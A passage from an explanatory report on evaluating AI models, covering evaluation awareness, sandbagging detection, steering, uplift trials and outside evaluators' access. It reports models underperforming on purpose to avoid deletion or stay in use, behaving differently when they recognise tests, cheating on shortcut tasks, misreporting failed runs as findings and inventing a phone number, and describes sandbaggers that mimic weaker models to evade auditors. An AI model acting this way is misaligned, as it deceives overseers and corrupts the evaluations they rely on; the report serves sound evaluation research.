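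Deleting the sentence where a model mentions the test may also leave the recognition in place. Many models went back to discussing the test after the researchers cut the passage. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for recognition inside six open-weight models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The probe distinguished test prompts from real ones in every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. Even among prompts from the same test, the strength of the internal signal barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested.

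Montoya, Haskins and Adams show in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention testing. They trained models to write type hints, optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds, more often in tests than in real use. They then regenerated the reasoning until it no longer mentioned testing. The main model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. Because the researchers trained the models to do this, the result doesn't show how often such behaviour arises without training for it.

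The clearest sign that being told about a test changes a released model's behaviour comes from a small experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. peralice gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose the wording that seemed most telling. The experiment also measures only how the models act when told about the test, not whether they would have noticed it themselves.

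Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with Fable 5.2's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. peralice found that the model cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. A grader model judged that internal awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit's results or even tell which way they are wrong.

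Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organisation, tested early versions of Opus 4.6 and declined to give an alignment assessment. According to Heidari and colleagues, the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo considered its own results unreliable. AISI had found such remarks in only 2.3% of interactions with Opus 4.6, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the test.

METR raised a related concern when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6. The model behaved well on the original prompts from a published alignment test but not on reworded versions, which METR took as a sign that training had fitted the model to that test. METR gave "Uncertain" as its level of agreement with the claim that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals.

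### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer might train or instruct a model to do it to avoid regulation. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, also considers a model that holds back to improve its own chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A developer could even cause sandbagging by accident, if training a model to stop refusing openly leads it to give poor answers instead.

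The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes sandbag, or strategically underperform, when prompted to. It found no evidence that any had tried to do so spontaneously.

According to O'Brien's account of a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test after finding a note that said high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. This is a borderline case because nobody had told the model to score badly or protect itself, but the researchers had planted the reason for doing so. Apollo later reported that Meta's Muse Spark also deliberately underperformed in Apollo's tests to stay in use, and that it named Apollo and METR in its reasoning. These cases show that some models will underperform on purpose when a scenario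 gives them a motive, but not that models do so on ordinary capability tests.

To check Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging, Anthropic had a grader model read 500 random transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cyber tests. The grader rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. Finding no cases in 800 transcripts would normally put the true rate below about 0.4%, but only for sandbagging that a reader would recognise from the transcript.

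A well-trained sandbagger may show no detectable sign that it is underperforming on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five versions of an open model, and the other had to find which ones were sandbagging. Two versions underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

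After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had flagged all three honest models as sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. The hardest sandbaggers to catch had learned to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

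Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored full performance in every sandbagger, though training on other tests did not. Some of the honest models improved too, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. That hardly matters to an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the one to report. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a precaution, but warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons may be harder to unlock than one with a trained-in password. The method suits questions with a clear right answer better than open-ended work.

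Another method adds small random changes to the model's weights. These changes would normally lower a score, but in work by Tice and colleagues, cited in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025), they sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging models, apparently because they disrupted the underperformance more than the ability. Like training, this method requires access to the weights, which many outside evaluators don't have.

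### Making tests look like real use

Evaluators can try to remove the clues that a prompt is a test. Xiong and colleagues (2025) rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary messages, with less structure and formatting, and gave both versions to several leading models. On the rewritten prompts, deception fell by about 25% on average and honesty rose by about 13%. The test-like prompts had made the models look worse, whereas evaluators usually fear that models will look better when they recognise a test.

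*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open-weight models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness, even in capable models, and this is much less work than building a convincing fake company. Anthropic has also been doing the more laborious work of basing scenarios on real internal transcripts, yet Mythos 5.2 still voiced more suspicion than its predecessors.

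OpenAI's approach is to take a real conversation with identifying details removed, delete the last reply, and have the new model write its own. In OpenAI's tests, models could barely tell these conversations from actual use. Li and colleagues found one remaining clue: the earlier replies still have the style of the model that wrote them. The difference persisted even when they replaced the last nine messages.

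Tests built this way are probably the best available for behaviour that turns up in everyday work, such as misreporting results. They help much less with dangerous capabilities, because ordinary users rarely ask for the tasks an evaluator needs to test, so a request to design a pathogen will look like a test however naturally it is worded.

### Steering a model to act as if deployed

Activation steering leaves the test alone and changes the model while it runs. An evaluator gives the model pairs of prompts, one saying that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Averaging the difference in activations over n pairs gives a direction, v:

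v = (1/n) × Σ (activation for real user − activation for evaluator)

During the test, the evaluator adds a multiple of v to the model's activations at each step, which pushes them towards the "real user" side.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model they had trained to recognise tests and add type hints to its code when it did. With steering, the model behaved in tests as it did in real use. They calculated the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so it wasn't tailored to the habit they wanted to remove. However, the habit was harmless and deliberately instilled, and a model that learned during ordinary training to hide something might respond differently.

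Heidari and colleagues later used the same 16 prompt pairs on other models and found that strong steering can damage a model's performance. At some settings, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers. In a capability test, an evaluator could mistake that damage for a lack of ability.

Steering can also change the behaviour under test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried nine versions of it on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Of four taken from Anthropic's model reports, only one affected the model's awareness of being tested, and it also changed how harmful the model was. A newly designed version could raise or lower awareness, but it made the model less harmful at every strength. When a steered model behaves better or worse, the evaluator therefore can't tell whether the cause is a change in the model's belief about being tested or a direct effect of the steering.

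For now, steering is more useful for checking another result than as a result by itself. An evaluator could run a propensity test normally, with steering, and with a random change of the same size. If only the steered runs give a different result, awareness may well have affected the original score, and the evaluator should look for the same behaviour in records of real use.

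## From test scores to effects in the real world

Even when a model performs as well as it can on a sound test, doesn't cheat, and behaves as it would in ordinary use, a firm still has to work out whether the score applies to its own work. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. It is separate from construct validity, because a test can measure programming skill well and still poorly predict what happens when a company gives its programmers the model.

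### What tests leave out

In the calendar repair, the agent received a clear complaint, worked alone for an hour or so, and submitted its work to a free and instant grader. At a firm, the same repair would differ in several ways:

- **Unclear goals.** A customer may only report that the calendar "is acting up". thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one blogger's impression, but few benchmarks would detect the fault if it is real.
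- **Other people.** A colleague may be changing the same file, and a manager may have to approve the repair.
- **Long duration.** A clumsy repair can pass every test today and make the next ten repairs slower.
- **Costly mistakes.** An agent that deletes appointments in a test loses a mark, while at a firm it loses customers.
- **Checking.** Somebody has to read the agent's changes and decide whether to trust them.

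Most of these differences make a test score too optimistic. Kapoor and colleagues add that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. But a score can also be too low. An agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, which a person at the firm would solve in seconds. So an evaluator can't correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

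### How an uplift study works

An uplift study directly measures an AI system's effect on people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system, so the two groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. The control group keeps its ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Without them, the measured effect would include help that people can already get elsewhere. The researchers also decide beforehand what counts as success, because otherwise they could choose whichever outcome favoured one group.

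The number of participants determines how small an effect the study can detect. If 40% of people succeed without the system and 60% succeed with it, the study needs nearly 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting half that difference takes about four times as many people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed this design with 153 participants. The researchers registered the trial before it began, and their statistical plan before learning which group each participant was in. Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

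Those figures give an approximate 95% interval for the effect, from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 7. If the models had enabled a quarter of the novices to finish, the trial would very probably have shown it. But the null result doesn't rule out a gain of 7 points, which would have doubled the success rate. The group with language models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are consistent with a modest harm, no effect or a large benefit.

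The result also applies only to the people and models in the trial. Experts might benefit more from the same models than novices did, and novices might do better with the much stronger models of late 2026.

Without a control group, researchers have to rely on someone's guess about what would have happened. In two exercises for the Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted by thezvi, 13 of 16 participants in one and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Nobody did the work without the model, so researchers can't check either estimate.

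### Developers who thought they were faster

METR's 2025 trial of software developers shows how wrong such guesses can be. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

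That trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is weak evidence about current ones. The gap between perceived and measured speed remains more relevant, because companies still often rely on their staff's impressions.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI appeared to reduce the time returning developers spent on tasks by 18%, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

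In February 2026, METR announced that these results were unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

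Held-back tasks can bias the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and doesn't affect the other eight. The total falls from 100 hours to 82, a saving of 18%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will show no saving.

There were other problems too. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long each task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers also said the quality of their work sometimes differed between the two conditions, which comparing hours doesn't measure.

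Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The objection is correct because both intervals include zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that newer models speed developers up. This is plausible because the missing tasks and people probably made the estimated speedup too low, but the conclusion depends more on that argument and on interviews than on the measured times.

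### Measuring uplift when nobody will work without AI

One solution is to give everybody AI and vary which model they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

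Because everyone does the same task, participants can't keep the work that AI does best out of the study. But the study can't show how much either model helps compared with none. It also covers only one task with an easily measured result, the sort of work models tend to do well. If such work takes up 40% of a researcher's time and the rest is unaffected, speeding it up 1.8 times makes the researcher only about 1.2 times as fast overall.

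Surveys and records of everyday use cover a much wider range of work. METR (2026) considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence because they are cheap, but flawed because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. Usage records are plentiful, but people choose when to use AI, so the tasks they do with it differ from those they do without it.

Even good access to a company's records may not settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't weigh it.

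### Benchmark scores compared with real work

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, with 100% meaning the work is acceptable as it stands.

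The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, since Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met mostly the easier requirements.

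One of the failures would be hard for an automatic grader to catch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who made the same mistake could mislead everyone who read the report.

In November, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reported another round with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Again, none met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's capabilities index. The results show that a model can get a record score on the index and still fail at ordinary office work, but they can't show how the models would do at an accounting firm, because the tasks come from one small research organisation.

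The test is also biased towards tasks that models fail. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep dropping tasks that models can already do, the average score will understate how much of the job AI can do.

OpenAI's October completion rates, 46% for research tasks of two to four hours and 35% for those of four to eight, were up from 23% and 13% in March. The rates also vary widely by type of work. The table combines two overlapping breakdowns, one from OpenAI and the other from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*:

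| Type of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The figure in the last row is far below the 80% that the best model scored on SWE-Bench Pro. The two figures involve different tasks, but a manager who used the benchmark score to predict the result in the last row would have greatly overestimated it.

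OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in which tasks its researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). If researchers delegate mainly the tasks they expect the agents to complete, the rates will also overstate how well the agents do on research tasks in general.

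A completion rate also leaves out the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the task takes c + (1 − p)h hours of human time on average. Delegating saves time only if

c < p × h.

If an AI system has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, using it saves time on average only if checking its work takes less than 1 hour 23 minutes. At 25%, the limit is 45 minutes. This calculation assumes the person catches every mistake and can't reuse any part of a failed attempt. The first assumption is doubtful, because TechRadar reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

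### Testing in the open

Open-world evaluations, such as the App Store trial, add some of the missing conditions to the test. They don't have to take place in a live setting. Kapoor and colleagues also count Anthropic's compiler project, in which agents built a compiler in an isolated environment, because it was one very long task that researchers studied closely.

Reading the transcript can reveal problems that a passing grade hides. A grader that only checked whether Apple had accepted the app would have recorded a pass. The transcript showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review form and had made one avoidable request for help, after forgetting where it had stored some credentials. A company would want to know about both problems before letting an agent submit forms in its name.

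These trials also have weaknesses. In the examples Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, human help often determined whether a run succeeded, so a careless write-up can credit the agent with a person's work. Most accounts come only from the people who ran the experiment. An agent may also do better next year only because it found a solution newly published online. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend recording every intervention, reporting costs and releasing the transcripts.

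### Matching abilities to tasks

Few organisations can afford an open-ended trial for every task. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper way to decide what to try first. It adapts the ability profiles of Zhou and colleagues to 18 abilities that matter at work, such as working memory and social understanding. Employees separately rate how important each ability is for their work. Combining these ratings with the profiles gives a suitability score for each pairing of system and task.

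Employees know their own work well but are poor judges of what an unfamiliar AI system can do, so it helps that the method asks them only about the work. When a new model comes out, the organisation needs a new ability profile but can reuse the employees' answers.

Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems and surveyed 410 employees in six fields. The systems' scores varied more between abilities than between model families, so the choice of task may matter more than the choice of supplier. But the employees' answers were similar across different kinds of work, which limits how well the method can separate suitable tasks from unsuitable ones.

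Weighting abilities by importance also doesn't ensure that a system meets a job's minimum requirements. Suppose the weights for a complaints desk are 50% for memory, 30% for planning and 20% for social understanding. A system with levels of 5, 5 and 1 has a weighted average of 4.2, higher than a system with level 4 in all three. But if handling complaints requires at least level 3 in social understanding, the higher-scoring system will fail at the job. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for such minimums, and recommend using the scores to choose candidates for a pilot.

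### Which inferences have good support

Test results best predict performance in real use when both involve the same work. Epoch AI had good reason to automate its basic charts because it had tested the model on the same kind of chart and judged the results by its usual standard. A successful open-world trial shows that a system can do a job, but it is weak evidence of how often the system will succeed.

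A randomised trial supports a conclusion about similar people using the same models. Applying that conclusion to a newer model is riskier because it assumes that the model's new abilities don't affect the outcome. METR's comparison of two models provides some evidence about this assumption for a single research task, but not for laboratory biology.

Inferring from a model's knowledge that it will give practical help, such as from a high virology score that it will help a novice succeed in the laboratory, relies mostly on analogy, and the biology trial provided little evidence for it. Inferring from coding scores that a company will develop software faster is also an analogy, because it assumes that the time spent writing code is what limits the company's speed.

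A firm that wants better evidence can run its own trial. It could include every incoming request of a suitable kind, so that staff can't hold any back, and have an agent try a random half of them first. It would then count all staff time spent on each request, including checking and corrections over the next three months. With a few hundred requests, the firm would learn more about its own savings than it could from any public benchmark, though it would have to repeat the trial after a major change of model.

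## Access, time and independence for outside evaluators

A firm can learn from its own trial whether a released model saves its staff time, but not whether the developer was right to release it. The tests behind that decision are run before release, often on versions that customers never get. The developer usually runs these tests itself, choosing the tasks and deciding which results count as dangerous and which to publish. It may also lose money if the results delay the release.

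A developer can publish accurate numbers and still mislead readers by leaving out a test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cite cases in which developers reported results only with safeguards on. An outsider with enough access can test the model with safeguards off. Outsiders may also think of methods the developer didn't, and they are less likely to overstate a danger if they have time to rerun their tests.

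Sometimes a developer finds a problem just by preparing for an outside review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

Developers have good reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. A malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model that has no safeguards. The probabilities a model gives to each possible next token can reveal details of its design. People who evaluate models for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Outside testing also takes the developer's staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

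### What each level of access can support

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to clarify it. Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's full written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and permission to train it further. White-box access also lets the evaluator read and change the model's activations.

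Each level in the table includes everything in the one before. The last column is an interpretation of the strongest claim an evaluator could reasonably make at each level.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Outputs, written reasoning, versions without safety training or filters | System prompt, tools, topics covered in training, how the safeguards work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 | "The model can do this" |
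| AL2 (grey-box) | Further training, token probabilities, sampling settings, filter responses | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 | "Serious efforts to bring out this ability failed" |
| AL3 (white-box) | Activations, gradients (the signals used in training), the filters themselves | Makeup of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 | "The developer's evidence supports its verdict" |

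At AL1, failing to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Evaluators without early access are even worse off, because they have to test the commercial product, where filters can hide an ability and usage limits can prevent them from collecting enough runs.

Access to token probabilities helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who sees only its answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An evaluator who can read the probabilities gets the rate from a single query. This works only for short answers. If the model reasons at length first, its answer depends on that reasoning, which varies between runs, so the evaluator still needs many runs.

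Permission to train the model matters more for claims that it can't do something than for claims that it can. In the contest between AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, training brought out the hidden abilities of every sandbagging model, but an evaluator at AL1 couldn't have used that method.

At AL3, an evaluator can look for signs that the model recognises a test without mentioning it, and can compare the developer's published results with the full records. But the contest also showed the limits of white-box methods, since the searching team used probes and still flagged honest models.

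Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The matching is their interpretation of the Code, which can be read in other ways, and it relies on public information about what companies provide. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. As far as they could tell when they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

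The proposal is inconsistent about time. It describes AL1 as leaving evaluators too little time to rerun tests or design their own, yet it sets the same minimum of 20 working days for AL1 and AL2. The 20 days are still a useful reference point because they come from the Code, which treats that period as appropriate for most model evaluations.

More of one kind of access can't always make up for too little of another. For instance, an evaluator with only a week can make little use of a thousand pages of internal test reports. Some hidden behaviours are also very hard to find from outputs alone, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

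### Who decides how much access is enough

Apollo Research argues that evaluators can no longer rely on black-box tests for behaviour such as deception, because models recognise tests and may act differently. Its 2026 paper with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, reports an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers needed permission to edit the model's reasoning while it ran, which ordinary access doesn't include.

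Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which detected awareness of being tested in 0.8% of cases from the model's writing and in 6.5% from its activations. Apollo concludes from this kind of evidence that evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That conclusion is too strong, because adding or removing remarks about being tested usually changed very little in the experiment on eight open-weight models. But the o3 result shows that the effect can be large, and an evaluator who can't run the check can't tell whether it is large or small in a given case.

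As a minimum, Apollo wants evaluators to have the following:

- the model's raw written reasoning
- permission to train the model further
- versions with reduced safeguards
- the relevant tools
- the model's intermediate activations

It adds a parity rule that outside evaluators should get an equivalent of any method the developer's own team used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from these changes because it tests models for the leading developers, but the parity rule is sensible. A developer that has already built a tool for its own tests can't easily argue that the tool is unnecessary or impossible to provide. The rule wouldn't help with methods the developer never used.

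The security objections are serious but mostly manageable. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, identifies the main threats as theft of intellectual property, manipulation of the model and its use as a weapon, and sets kinds of access against these risks in a matrix. RUSI recommends giving evaluators only the access and data they need, for a limited time, but also advises against letting security concerns get in the way of safety-critical evaluations.

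RUSI also wants everyone to use the same terms for levels of access, and Apollo's list illustrates the need. Apollo presents the list as a case for white-box access, but the January taxonomy classifies raw reasoning and model versions without safety training as black-box access, and it classifies further training and a view of some activations as grey-box access. A developer could reject "white-box access" as too risky and still provide most of what Apollo asks for.

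A common safeguard is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let evaluators test it through an interface. This protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's, because the developer may be able to record the test items. An evaluator who wants to reuse those items needs a promise that the developer won't store them or train on them.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate". It describes three uses: checking the developer's own evaluation, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff the developer lacks. The third use adds to the developer's capacity but isn't meant as an independent check on its claims. The Forum thinks outside work can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. It notes that repeating a full evaluation is expensive, may expose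 trade secrets and can be hard to do exactly, and that few organisations are qualified to do it.

The Frontier Model Forum sensibly recommends repeating the tests when a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold. Anthropic's estimate of 1.88 against a threshold of 2 is such a case. But the Forum leaves the timing and depth of outside testing to the developer, while Apollo would make the developer justify withholding access. Solving the security problems wouldn't settle this disagreement, because evaluators can't fully check a developer's judgement if their access depends on it.

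### Four days with Astra

Time is often the tightest limit. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and in the end got four days.

Four days isn't enough to rule out a dangerous ability, particularly in biology, where the 2026 trial with novices lasted eight weeks in the laboratory. Like SecureBio, other outside evaluators have had little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, and that he expects the problem to get worse. In 2025, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

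The public knows about the four days because of AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Several evaluation organisations have adopted it and answer questions about the conditions of each evaluation and their conflicts of interest. In its answers, SecureBio reported the agreed time, the actual time and the reduction in scope, and noted that according to AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

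AEF-1 also covers what evaluators should receive. Charnock and colleagues list system prompts, information about training, the developer's existing test results and known weaknesses, where relevant. If customers will be able to train the model further, evaluators should be able to as well. The standard can't make a developer provide any of this, but it lets readers see what evaluators didn't receive, which they couldn't learn from a line about outside testing in a system card.

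A longer evaluation also has drawbacks, since the model may change while the tests are running. This happened in November 2025, when METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR got an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second version as final, but a day later it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. The evaluation took about two weeks, but most of the published results come from tests that METR ran after the warning.

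### Contracts, money and personal ties

METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also depended on OpenAI's word. OpenAI assured METR that:

- it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant abilities
- it hadn't directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results

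METR asked the right questions but didn't verify the answers, which were brief assurances. In the January taxonomy, such assurances are the lowest grade of information about internal tests. At the higher grades, developers describe their methods and then provide full reports and transcripts.

METR could see the model's written reasoning, but only through a service that didn't guarantee OpenAI would delete the data. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging, though it called the sample very limited. An evaluator in this position may have to choose between reading the reasoning and keeping its test items secret.

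METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Both sides informally understood that the staff would review it for confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions, and METR says it made no changes it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

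An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR gets free computing and early access to models from AI companies, and has disclosed that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". It says it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. It also works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

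These ties haven't stopped METR from publishing criticism, such as its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version after that review. Published criticism shows that an evaluator is willing to disagree, but readers can't know whether it would have been harsher if the evaluator didn't need access to the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power", and thinks that would change only if the law required them to admit evaluators.

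Finding people without such ties is hard. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, says the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, whose experience includes nuclear safety, says people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Excluding them all would leave few people able to do the work, so it is more realistic to disclose personal ties and keep anyone who has them away from the final verdict.

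Commercial conflicts are easier to avoid. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. NPR calls it the first arrangement of its kind in the field. Evaluators inside the company can follow up a surprising result the same day and notice evidence that the company never thought to send. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's AI tools, so a damaging finding could hurt a product that the evaluators' own firm is promoting. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the conflict. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

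Accenture's evaluators may still be impartial, but readers would have more reason to trust a favourable verdict if the companies explained who can overrule the evaluators, whether the evaluators can publish without permission, and what separates them from Accenture's sales work.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic has grown since 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw an unredacted risk report and an internal review, received written answers and interviewed staff. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 risk report in March 2026, with access to five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions. It then published two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, and comparing them shows what deeper access adds.

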